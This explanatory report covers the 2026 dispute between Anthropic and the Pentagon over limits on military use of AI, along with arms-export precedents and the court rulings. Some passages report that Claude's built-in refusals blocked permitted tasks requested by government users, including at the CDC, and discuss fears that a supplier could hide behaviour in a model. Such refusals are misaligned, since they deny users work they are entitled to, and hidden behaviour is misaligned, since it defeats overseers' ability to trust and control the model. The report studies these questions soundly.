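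In a hypothetical drone swarm attack, an officer orders fifty drones to destroy armoured vehicles in a valley, and the drones choose which vehicles to hit. Anthropic surely meant to prohibit this, but its wording may not, because the person who approves the mission is arguably a human in the kill chain, and Amodei described the weapons he objected to as ones that take humans out of the loop "entirely". Under OpenAI's text, whether the attack is allowed depends on Pentagon policy, and the Pentagon's directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment". OpenAI replies that it provides its models only through the cloud, so they can't run on the drones. Anthropic reportedly thought this made no difference, because a model that directed such weapons would run in the cloud anyway.

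A flat ban on autonomous weapons also forbids the interceptor, which hardly anyone objects to, so the exception that Anthropic says it offered was important. OpenAI's and Google's texts need no exception because their wording is vague, and vague wording helps a buyer with a good case as much as one with a bad case.

In a hypothetical case, a military unit intercepts a foreign officer's calls, some of them with Americans, and uses a model to summarise them all. According to the blog post, Anthropic said late in the talks that it would allow work on material collected under FISA if it did not have to analyse bulk third-party data. OpenAI's amendment allows the summaries because nobody set out to watch the Americans. It is less clear whether the amendment allows an analyst to search the stored calls a month later for one American's name. That search is deliberate, but the amendment applies the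 word "use" to commercially acquired data, and the military intercepted these calls itself. The government would say that it was only querying the stored calls.

The exclusion of the NSA might prevent some of this. Laperruque asks whether it would apply in a joint task force that includes NSA staff, and whether it would stop the agency from asking another part of the Pentagon to run the query.

### The clause for federal purchases generally

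In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed a standard clause for civilian purchases that would have settled most of these questions in the buyer's favour. The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), gave the government an "irrevocable" licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's discretionary policies. The clause overrode any conflicting supplier terms, so Google's sentence about surveillance and weapons would have had no force. It also made the main contractor answerable for its AI supplier.

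The draft's "irrevocable" licence lasted only as long as the contract, and the parties to an individual order could agree to revise it. The supplier would have had to remove any separate filter that enforced company policy, but it would not have had to retrain the model, so refusals that came from the model's training might have remained.

GSA removed both provisions in June. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements*, the new draft limited the licence to the purposes and scope of work in the contract or order, and to features the supplier sells commercially. These limits came close to a list of permitted uses. The revised clause still took precedence over a supplier's conflicting policies, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*, so a company could not use policies on its website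 to narrow what the order allowed.

GSA issued the clause around October 1 without waiting for formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on October 19 and included changes that industry groups had asked for (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Some commenters on the drafts were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Their relief suggests that the March licence had not returned. The clause did not change Hegseth's January order, which covers the Pentagon's own contracts.

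### What a tighter clause would contain, and its price

The former CIA lawyer would stop tying the limits to existing statutes, because Congress wrote those statutes for other problems and agencies know how to work around them. The red lines the lawyer proposes instead are mostly about procedure. The supplier could review new kinds of use and withdraw its product from bad ones, and people would have to take a meaningful part in an autonomous weapon's decisions.

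The critics' complaints about OpenAI's text also suggest some plainly worded clauses. For surveillance, a clause could read: *The military will not use the system to search or combine records about people in the United States whom it does not individually suspect, however it obtained the records.* This covers the mosque, the foreign students and the later search of stored calls, and it avoids the words "surveillance", "intentionally" and "mass". For weapons, a clause could require a named person to approve each target or small group of targets, except in defence against incoming missiles and drones. The contract could also state that these definitions apply regardless of what current or future laws and directives permit.

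These clauses would prevent the buyer from doing some lawful things. For example, the surveillance clause would stop the military from searching purchased location data for strangers who repeatedly appear near its bases, which may be a good way to find spies. The clause would need exceptions for emergencies, each drafted as carefully as the clause itself.

Approving targets would take less labour than one might expect. If an officer spent 30 minutes on each of the 1,000 targets struck on the first day in Iran, the work would take 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts. The main drawbacks are that some targets move within those 30 minutes, and that drones without a radio link could attack only targets someone had approved before the link was lost.

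Review by the supplier would burden the Pentagon most, because it would have to describe secret plans to a company and wait for an answer, much like the telephone call Michael complained about. The former CIA lawyer considers this review key, but clear definitions should probably come first, since they protect the public without giving the supplier a say in operations.

A right to withdraw would also have to override any standard disputes clause in the contract. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that this clause obliges a defence contractor to "proceed diligently with performance" until the dispute is over. The AI companies' 2025 awards were a more flexible kind of agreement and may not include it. OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the government broke the terms, but it has not published its termination provisions. A supplier could ask for the right to suspend only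 the disputed use while everything else kept running. The military would then risk losing one function in a crisis and would have to decide in advance how to manage without it.

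## How supplier limits have been enforced in practice

To enforce a usage restriction, a supplier has to learn that the buyer has broken it, have enough proof to act, and have a remedy that the buyer would rather avoid. A right to suspend a disputed use, for example, helps only if the supplier finds out about the use.

Suppose an analyst uses Claude, inside Palantir's software on a classified network, to compile files on people who attended a protest. Few Anthropic employees have the clearance to see the request, and one who saw it could not lawfully describe it to uncleared colleagues or to a journalist. Palantir is better placed to notice, but it has its own Pentagon business to protect. The government also keeps the logs if it runs the servers. Anthropic seems to have already had trouble finding out how the military used Claude. Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the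 Minab strike, and according to the disputed account of the Maduro raid, an Anthropic executive had to ask Palantir whether the military had used Claude.

Proving a breach in court may be impossible when the evidence is secret. In 1991 the Navy cancelled a stealth aircraft, the A-12, and demanded about $1.35 billion back from its makers. The companies argued that the government had withheld secret information they needed to build it. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that judges could not assess this defence without exposing state secrets, so it awarded neither side any money. An AI supplier whose case depended on classified logs might also be left without a remedy.

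Even a supplier that won in court would probably get damages rather than an order to stop, because American courts rarely order the federal government to carry out a contract. The damages might be small, since the people in the files would have suffered most of the harm. A supplier whose contract is with Palantir may have no claim against the Pentagon. Suppliers therefore have to rely mostly on what they can do without a court.

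### The means an AI supplier has

A supplier can train its model to refuse certain tasks. These refusals need no monitoring, so they work even on networks that the supplier can't see. But the model can base a refusal only on what the user tells it. An analyst could ask for a program that matches location records to home addresses, which is ordinary code, and then run it on another computer to carry out surveillance without using the model again.

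A supplier can update filters that are separate from the model faster than it can retrain the model, but whoever runs the servers can usually switch the filters off. A supplier that runs the model on its own cloud keeps control of the filters, sees how much the customer uses the service and can end access. Staff with security clearances who work with the military can learn the purpose of a request, which no filter can reliably detect. A contract could also give a cleared auditor the right to inspect the logs, though the Pentagon might prefer its own inspector general to do it.

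OpenAI says it enforces its red lines through cloud-only deployment, a "safety stack" of filters and other protections that it runs, cleared engineers and safety researchers, and its contract, which it can terminate for a breach. It says this lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses them. Its published list of safeguards does not include a right to audit the Pentagon's own records.

A guest post on Astral Codex Ten argued that only the technical safeguards could work, and only if OpenAI was allowed to use them to block some lawful requests. A national security lawyer consulted for the post was very sceptical that the Pentagon would let OpenAI's staff play a meaningful part in sensitive work.

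The size of the Defense Department may be less of an obstacle to oversight by a supplier than The Intercept suggests. The department has more than 2 million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian employees, and The Intercept doubts that a company's experts could oversee it. Suppose military users send a million requests a day, of which 100 cross a red line. A filter that catches 90 of these and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others would produce about 1,090 alerts. At five minutes each, a dozen people with security clearances could read them all. They would still have to recognise a breach from a few lines of text, and somebody senior would have to listen to them. A former Pentagon official asked The Intercept whether even a one-star general could raise such a problem without the defense secretary moving him to another post.

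### What exporting governments demand

As Hegseth said, Boeing has no say in how the US Air Force uses its planes, but governments that export weapons routinely tell foreign armed forces what they may do with them. In an end-use agreement, the buyer promises to use the weapons only for certain purposes and usually not to pass them on without permission.

*U.S. Defense Articles and Services Supplied to Foreign Recipients* (Grimmett, 2012), a report for Congress, describes how the United States restricts the use of weapons it supplies. The buyer must agree to use them only for the purpose for which they were supplied, unless the president consents to another. Since November 1999, new agreements for items on the US munitions list have also had to preserve the US government's right to verify credible reports of misuse. The president must tell Congress if he receives information that a "substantial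 violation" may have occurred. If he or Congress formally determines that one did, the buyer loses further sales, credits and deliveries, although the president can sometimes let cash sales and existing orders continue for the sake of US security.

On paper, this gives the US government most of what an AI supplier lacks. But presidents avoided the formal determination, and neither a president nor Congress made one between 1976, when Congress rewrote the law, and Grimmett's report in 2012. The statute doesn't define "legitimate self-defense", which leaves plenty of room for interpretation. When Israel used American aircraft to bomb the Palestine Liberation Organization's headquarters in Tunis in 1985, the Reagan administration called the raid "understandable as an expression of self-defense" and found no violation.

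U.S. presidents have preferred to delay deliveries, which they can do without accusing an ally of wrongdoing. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in June 1981, Reagan held back 14 F-16s and two F-15s, then released them all that August. The Biden administration paused some sales to Saudi Arabia in 2021 because of the harm Saudi operations in Yemen were doing to civilians.

In February 2024 President Biden required countries receiving American weapons to give written assurances that they would obey the law of armed conflict. That May, his administration reported that it was "reasonable to assess" that Israel had used American weapons in ways inconsistent with that law, but it accepted Israel's assurances as credible and continued to supply them. The requirement did not make the United States any more willing to punish a close ally. President Trump rescinded it in February 2025.

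### Cluster munitions in Lebanon

A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that scatters dozens or hundreds of small explosives over a wide area. Many fail to explode at first and go on killing people for years. The agreement covering cluster munitions the US supplied to Israel is secret, but according to Global Policy Forum, it is generally understood to forbid using them in populated areas or against targets that are not clearly military.

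During Israel's 1982 invasion of Lebanon, the Reagan administration investigated whether Israel had used American cluster bombs against civilian targets. It banned new exports of them to Israel on July 19 and lifted the ban in November 1988. Human Rights Watch's *Israel and Cluster Munitions* concludes that American restrictions on use during the 1978 and 1982 conflicts had little apparent effect. The export ban left Israel with the bombs it already had, and Israel could make its own. By 2002 a state-owned Israeli company had produced more than 60 million submunitions of one type.

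Israel used cluster munitions again in Lebanon in 2006. Human Rights Watch (2007) cites estimates that they contained between 2.6 million and 4 million submunitions, most of them American-made. In Lebanese towns, researchers found American bomb casings stamped with loading dates from September 1973. By January 2008, clearance teams had destroyed about 140,000 unexploded submunitions, roughly 94% of them American types.

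Officials had the physical evidence but disagreed about what it proved. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *State Dept. to report today on Israeli cluster-bomb use* (2007), mid-level officials at the Pentagon and the State Department thought Israel had broken the restrictions. Others in both departments argued that it was defending itself against Hezbollah's rockets and had committed a technical violation at worst. The report to Congress was classified, and the State Department's spokesman, Sean McCormack, would say only that "there may likely could have been some violations" (quoted by JTA, a Jewish news agency). Several officials expected little further action, and no formal determination followed.

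In December 2007 Congress barred further exports of cluster munitions unless at least 99% of the submunitions explode as intended and the buyer agrees to use them only against clearly defined military targets, away from civilians. One of the main American types used in Lebanon had failed between 5% and 23% of the time in tests, so the rule was close to an export ban. It was also much easier to enforce than the secret agreement, because American officials could test the weapons before they left the country and didn't have to judge an ally's conduct afterwards.

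President Biden waived the reliability rule in July 2023 to send cluster shells to Ukraine. Ukraine promised in writing to record where it used them and not to fire them into urban areas where civilians lived. It was fighting for survival at the time, so its promise is good evidence that a serious military will sometimes accept such limits. But Ukraine was asking another government for weapons it couldn't get in the same quantity elsewhere, while the Pentagon had other suppliers of AI.

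### The Arms Trade Treaty

The Arms Trade Treaty, which took effect in December 2014, regulates sellers. A member state may not authorise a transfer of conventional weapons if it knows at the time that the buyer would use them for genocide, crimes against humanity or certain war crimes, including attacks directed against civilians. For other exports, the state must assess the risk of serious violations and refuse if the risk is overriding.

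The bar on known misuse would rarely stop a sale to a buyer that says it will never attack civilians, because it applies only if the seller knows otherwise. The risk assessment is more demanding, since a buyer's record can count against its assurances. In February 2024 a Dutch appeal court relied on this kind of assessment and on stricter European rules to order the Netherlands to stop exporting F-35 parts to Israel. Parts could still reach Israel through other countries in the aircraft programme. In October 2025 the Dutch Supreme Court held that the government should make the assessment itself and told it to carry out a new one.

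The treaty has little bearing on the American dispute. The United States signed it in 2013 but never ratified it, and in 2019 said it did not intend to join. The treaty applies to transfers between countries, so it wouldn't cover an American company's sales to the Pentagon. Its list of weapons includes combat aircraft and missiles but not general-purpose language models.

### Promises that buyers kept

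Switzerland sold Germany ammunition for anti-aircraft guns on the condition that Germany would not pass it on without Swiss consent. In 2022 Germany asked to send some to Ukraine, and Switzerland refused because of its neutrality. Germany kept its promise, even though it badly wanted to help Ukraine and Switzerland could not have physically stopped the shipment. The German arms company Rheinmetall then set up a production line for the ammunition in Germany.

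The United States also limited lawful uses of its weapons in Ukraine. Until November 2024 it forbade Ukraine to fire American long-range missiles deep into Russia, although military airfields there were lawful targets. This was close to a hard limit, because Ukraine couldn't waive it and the law of armed conflict didn't require it. Ukraine objected loudly but largely complied, because it needed more deliveries and a strike with an American missile would have been hard to hide. The Pentagon reportedly also altered the launchers it sent in 2022 so they couldn't fire the longest-range missiles. Meanwhile, Ukraine built drones that could reach the same kinds of targets.

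### Google and Project Maven

In 2017, Google took on work for the Pentagon's Project Maven through another contractor, ECS Federal. Google's software helped to identify vehicles and other objects in drone video. The public learned of Google's role in March 2018 from the technology site Gizmodo, after employees had begun arguing about it inside the company. More than 3,000 employees had signed a protest letter by early April, and about a dozen resigned, although the Pentagon had not broken any promise to Google.

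On June 1, 2018, Google told its staff that it would not renew its Project Maven contract with the Pentagon, which ran until March 2019. A week later it published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. The Pentagon continued the program with other companies, including Palantir.

The principles bound only Google, which could change them. It removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, after less than seven years, and in April 2026 it confirmed its deal for "any lawful government purpose". Its employees had enforced the limit in 2018 because they knew about the project and Google was afraid of losing them. Neither condition is likely to hold when the work is classified and only a few people know what it is.

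### SpaceX and Starlink

SpaceX had much more direct control over Starlink, the satellite internet service it began providing to Ukraine days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Ukrainian troops came to rely on it for communications, and then used it to control drones. In February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company had never meant Starlink for offensive use and had taken steps to limit its use for controlling drones. She referred to press reports of the practice, but SpaceX may have been able to detect it without them, because a satellite operator can tell where its terminals are and how they are moving.

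The best-known refusal came in September 2022, when Ukraine sent explosive sea drones towards the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. A biography of Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, at first reported that he had ordered the company's Starlink network switched off near the coast. Musk replied that the service had never been active there, and that he had refused an emergency request to activate it because he did not want SpaceX to be complicit in a major act of war. His biographer accepted the correction. The drones lost their connection and did not reach the fleet, so Musk's refusal prevented a lawful attack, since warships are lawful targets.

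This is very close to what Emil Michael feared from Anthropic. Even if the coverage boundary was fixed in advance, Ukraine still asked a company's chief executive for permission during an operation, and he refused. Amodei's distinction between agreed limits and ad hoc vetoes would have done little to help the Ukrainian officers, who apparently did not know where the boundary was.

Ukraine attacked Sevastopol with sea drones again at the end of October 2022, but it stayed with Starlink because nobody else offered a comparable network. The Pentagon also stayed with Starlink. In 2023 it began buying the service for Ukraine under its own contract, which gave the American government more say over the terms.

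SpaceX found it harder to keep out users it had never sold to. Ukrainian officials said in early 2024 that Russian troops were using Starlink terminals bought through intermediaries. SpaceX and Ukraine's defence ministry largely shut them out only in early 2026, by blocking terminals in Ukraine that users had not registered. Until then, SpaceX could locate a terminal near the front but couldn't easily tell which side was using it.

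### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's dispute with the Israeli military is the closest precedent for Anthropic's surveillance limit. Microsoft's standard terms forbid customers to use its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, even if the customer's own law allows it. Israel's defence ministry, a customer under those terms, used Microsoft's Azure cloud service along with AI tools such as translation.

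In May 2025, after employees protested, Microsoft (2025) announced that an internal review and an outside firm had found no evidence that Israel's Ministry of Defense had broken Microsoft's terms or used its technology to harm people in Gaza. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and assessed documents. Microsoft acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on a government cloud that other companies supplied.

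On August 6, The Guardian and two Israeli partners reported that Unit 8200, Israel's counterpart to the NSA, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. The reporting began with people who knew about the project, including members of the unit. According to The Guardian's account, which the Irish Examiner reprinted as *Microsoft blocks Israel's use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*, the project followed a 2021 meeting between the unit's commander and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Members of the unit described the project's ambition as "A million calls an hour". The archive held as much as 8,000 terabytes in a Dutch data centre.

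Microsoft had therefore cleared the ministry while the archive was on its own servers. According to *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, this happened because the people who knew the most told the first reviewers the least. Some of Microsoft's engineers in Israel were veterans of Unit 8200 and had worked directly with the unit to adapt Azure to its needs. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on security-cleared staff. The employees a military will trust with its secrets often sympathise with its work, and they may feel more loyal to the customer than to the company's terms of service.

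For the second review, Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling. The reviewers still did not open the customer's files, because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* on September 25 that the evidence came from the company's own business records. He said these records supported parts of The Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Dutch storage and AI services. He thanked the newspaper, whose sources had information that Microsoft couldn't get without breaking that promise.

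Storage records alone could hardly have proved the breach, because a bill for 8,000 terabytes looks the same whether the files contain phone calls or drone footage. Microsoft acted without direct proof and without having to persuade a judge. According to its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, Microsoft told the ministry that it had decided to disable the services, reviewed the decision with the ministry's representatives, and let them provide information showing that their use had complied with the terms. An AI supplier could write a similar procedure into a contract, allowing it to suspend a function after a credible report of misuse and leave the buyer to justify its use.

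Microsoft acted 50 days after the article appeared. Unit 8200 seems to have moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of publication, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud. CBS News noted that neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered The Guardian's questions. The surveillance probably continued. Microsoft had also disabled only a small subset of services, as critics told SiliconANGLE (2025), and most of its contract with the Israeli military stayed in force.

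Microsoft began strengthening its checks before national security contracts, gave employees an anonymous way to report misuse, and started reviewing how it manages security clearances abroad. IHRB reports that senior managers left the Israeli subsidiary and that Microsoft put the subsidiary under its French operation. European privacy law may have influenced these changes as much as the terms of service did, since the data was in the Netherlands and Microsoft faced legal risks there.

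The case also shows that a military can accept a supplier that judges individual requests. In the weeks after the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, Microsoft gave the Israeli government emergency help to find hostages, approving some requests and refusing others. Israel continued to buy from Microsoft.

### Why some limits held

Lawfare compares Microsoft's decision to a "kill switch" and argues that governments' growing reliance on technology companies gives those companies new practical power over surveillance. A supplier has that power only while it is still providing something. SpaceX could refuse coverage and Microsoft could close accounts, but Reagan could not recall cluster bombs already in Israeli depots. A model that the government runs on its own servers is more like the bombs, although the supplier could still withhold the next version.

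Whether the buyer had alternatives mattered just as much. Ukraine tolerated Starlink's limits because it had no equivalent, whereas Unit 8200 apparently needed only days to move its archive. Microsoft's terms would have had more effect if Amazon had refused to take the same data. The Pentagon now has agreements with several AI companies, which similarly weakens the limits any one of them sets.

Limits were also easier to enforce when the supplier could check them without knowing the buyer's purpose. A satellite operator can detect that a terminal has crossed a geographic boundary, and an American official could tell that a missile had landed deep inside Russia. A limit based on "populated areas" was more open to dispute. Microsoft needed informants to learn why its customer was storing so much data.

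Anthropic's weapons limit is probably easier to enforce than its surveillance limit. Building a weapon around a model takes engineers, contractors and months of tests, and the military would probably want the supplier's help. Any of those people might notice that no person would approve the weapon's targets, and the supplier could decline to help before anyone deployed it. But an analyst can search a purchased database in an afternoon. The supplier might notice that search if it ran the servers and its staff could read the request, but it would have little chance of noticing if the model ran on a classified government network under another company's contract.

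## What courts and Congress have decided

Anthropic's two lawsuits concern what the government did after the company refused to drop its limits on Claude. Anthropic has not gone to court to enforce the limits. The judges decided whether the government could lawfully treat the company as a threat to national security. They did not decide whether the limits were wise, because neither case required it.

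### What the designation does

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. Congress passed the older statute, section 3252, in 2010 because it worried that a globalised technology industry left military networks open to attack. It lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems, such as those used to process intelligence, command forces or operate as part of a weapon, if there is a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. Before acting, the secretary must consult procurement officials, determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress.

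The newer statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. It covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it, so the supplier does not have to be an adversary. An excluded supplier has 60 days to ask the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to review the decision (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

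The government had seldom used either power in public. Croxton (2026) reports in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the label usually goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments. The 2018 act is rarely used, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. Anthropic said that no American company had publicly received the label before.

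In his February 27 post, Hegseth wrote that no military contractor "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". A company that makes radar software for both the Pentagon and civilian airports, for example, would have had to give up Claude even for its airport work. In court, the government's lawyers described the section 3252 designation much more narrowly, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Under their reading, the company could keep using Claude for the airports and could even use it to write the military software, but it could not make Anthropic a formal subcontractor on the military project.

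The label can hurt a supplier well beyond its legal effect. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and one partner replaced Claude on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic estimated that the full set of restrictions would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. The government replied that the company's revenue had grown that spring, but a judge had suspended the restrictions by then, so the growth is weak evidence of their likely effect.

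### Judge Lin's ruling in California

Anthropic sued in San Francisco on March 9 over Hegseth's post, the section 3252 designation, and President Trump's order that every federal agency stop using its products. Judge Rita Lin suspended all three on March 26. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

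Lin first considered whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. Anthropic had to show that it had spoken on a public matter, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for those actions. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same if Anthropic had kept quiet.

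The government's entire written rationale was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, dated March 2, three days after Hegseth announced the designation. Michael wrote that the risk rose when Anthropic insisted on limits stricter than the law, and again when it sought an "approval role" in operations. He added that the company had begun behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press" and had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Lin concluded that the press campaign was the main reason.

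The memo alone does not quite establish that, since three of its four reasons are about something else. The history of the relationship is better evidence. Anthropic's limits had applied for two years, during which the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance and recorded no concern about its supply chain. Hegseth first threatened the designation after the press had reported the dispute. The breadth of the measures also fits punishment better than security, because even the housing finance regulator stopped using Claude, which did not make any weapon safer.

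Lin's reading of the insults is easier to dispute. Trump and Hegseth both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military, which she took to mean public pressure. But in the same sentence, Trump complained that the company wanted the Pentagon to obey its terms of service, which sounds at least as much like an objection to the contract.

The government argued that it would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech. On March 4, the day the formal letter arrived, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft: "I think we are very close here." Lin inferred that the government meant to punish Anthropic publicly and then quietly make a deal. The designation may instead have been a bargaining tool, which would make speech a less important motive. But that would hardly make the designation lawful, because Congress wrote section 3252 to keep saboteurs out of military systems,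 not to help the Pentagon win negotiations.

Lin also held that the government owed Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before barring it from federal work. A meeting in February might have corrected a basic technical error in Michael's memo, in which he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, a model does not change after delivery, and Anthropic cannot then access it, alter it or shut it down. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before installing it. The government dropped Michael's claim in court.

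The same evidence shows that Anthropic could do little to enforce its limits. It could not see what military users asked Claude. A monitor in the government version of the model recorded a risk score for each request, but it could not block requests, and Anthropic could not read the scores. The Pentagon's fear that a supplier would interfere in its operations was therefore unfounded, but Anthropic also could not be expected to catch a breach by itself.

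The government's remaining argument was stronger and concerned the next model. Its lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). A supplier could in principle train hidden behaviour into a new version, and testers might miss it. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other company's model. The argument therefore depends on Anthropic being less trustworthy than its competitors, and Lin found no articulable reason to think the company would sabotage its own product.

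She also held that Anthropic did not fit section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk. The government admitted procedural errors, and its record did not show which less intrusive measures it had considered, though the obvious one was to stop buying Claude. Anthropic lost only its claim that Trump's order had exceeded the president's powers and its claims against agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out the order.

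The ruling permanently blocked the designation but left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor by lawful means, MeriTalk reported. It therefore protects a supplier that argues publicly for limits, but doesn't give that supplier a right to the contract.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

Hegseth had also made a determination under the 2018 act on March 3, and only the D.C. Circuit could review it. In April that court refused to suspend the determination. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing the military's AI purchases in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

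On September 25 the court upheld the determination two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude presented a risk the act covers. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises their reasons. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once blocked tasks that government users requested. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation overseas.

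On speech, the majority found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because the company favoured more regulation of AI. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion. Katsas left it to the president and the defense secretary to decide "how best to balance the competing risks".

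The majority's point about refusals has some force, because a refusal can disrupt an operation whatever the supplier's motive. At the May hearing, Katsas and Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's distrust of the vendor might be reason enough for the supply-risk label, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). But the best-documented refusals in Lin's record happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and there is no sign in that record that the agency thought the refusals were malicious.

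Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, she read the act as covering suppliers that might sabotage a product, extract data from it or otherwise manipulate it. She thought the act's history concerned hostile states, and that a contractor openly enforcing its own terms was different.

Much depends on how broadly courts read "otherwise manipulate". Training a model to refuse certain requests does, in a sense, manipulate how the product works, but the phrase follows "sabotage" and "extract data", and courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering things similar to the rest. A published restriction is not much like sabotage, because the buyer knows about it before signing. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the majority for relying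 on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words point to a different kind of threat.

Henderson's reading seems more natural. On the majority's reading, it is hard to say which AI suppliers would be safe, since every major model refuses some requests. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the decision leaves contractors unsure what now counts as a risk. CCIA is a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, but companies that sell to the Pentagon have an obvious reason to worry.

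### How both rulings can stand

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 (2010) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (2018) |
| Actions reviewed | Trump's order, Hegseth's post and one designation | The other designation |
| Whose conduct can create a risk | An adversary's | Any person's |
| Why the government acted | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term |
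| Notice to Anthropic | Inadequate | Adequate |
| Result | Government lost on nearly every claim | Government won, 2–1 |

The two courts reviewed different decisions under different statutes, and neither has to follow the other. The government can therefore have a power under one law that it lacks under the other. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work on them. Civilian agencies may still buy Claude, and contractors may use it for other customers.

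The courts' results are easier to reconcile than their reasoning. Hegseth made both formal designations on the same day, in the same dispute, and he probably had the same motive for both, so one of the courts is likely wrong about why he acted. One difference between the cases is that Lin was also judging the two social media posts, which contained the angriest language and the widest bans. Someone could think that the posts were retaliation and that the narrower exclusion was a genuine procurement decision.

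Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. It argued that the panel had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree. Morse relies on three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that favoured the executive. That is a small sample, and appeals courts turn down nearly all such requests.

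The other way to get a single answer is through the Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from California. The government had already appealed Lin's March order there, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the two appeals courts disagreed about the First Amendment, the Supreme Court would have a good reason to take the case.

### What the refusal achieved

The Pentagon went ahead with replacing Claude while the lawsuits continued. Neither court stopped it, since even Lin's orders allowed the department to change suppliers. The deadline for finishing kept moving. The six months Trump had allowed ended on August 27. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that in early March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. That gave the department until the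 start of September.

On September 10, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved, that the rest would follow by the end of the month, and that everything on Palantir's Maven system had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). These figures are the Pentagon's own, and the department does not appear to have confirmed since then that the move is complete.

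OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok took over work on Maven. Michael, who had an interest in defending the change, said that Maven's users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok far faster than either. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, which lacked agents and access to email, more than the models on it.

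The refusal also pushed the Pentagon into using several suppliers, which Michael said it should have done anyway.

The break with the government was less complete than the posts suggested. In April, according to news reports that Lin cited, the Pentagon's National Security Agency began deploying Mythos, a model Anthropic was offering for defensive cybersecurity. Senior White House officials met Amodei that month to discuss working together on the model. Officials who believed that Anthropic might sabotage its software would probably not have wanted its newest product on an intelligence agency's networks.

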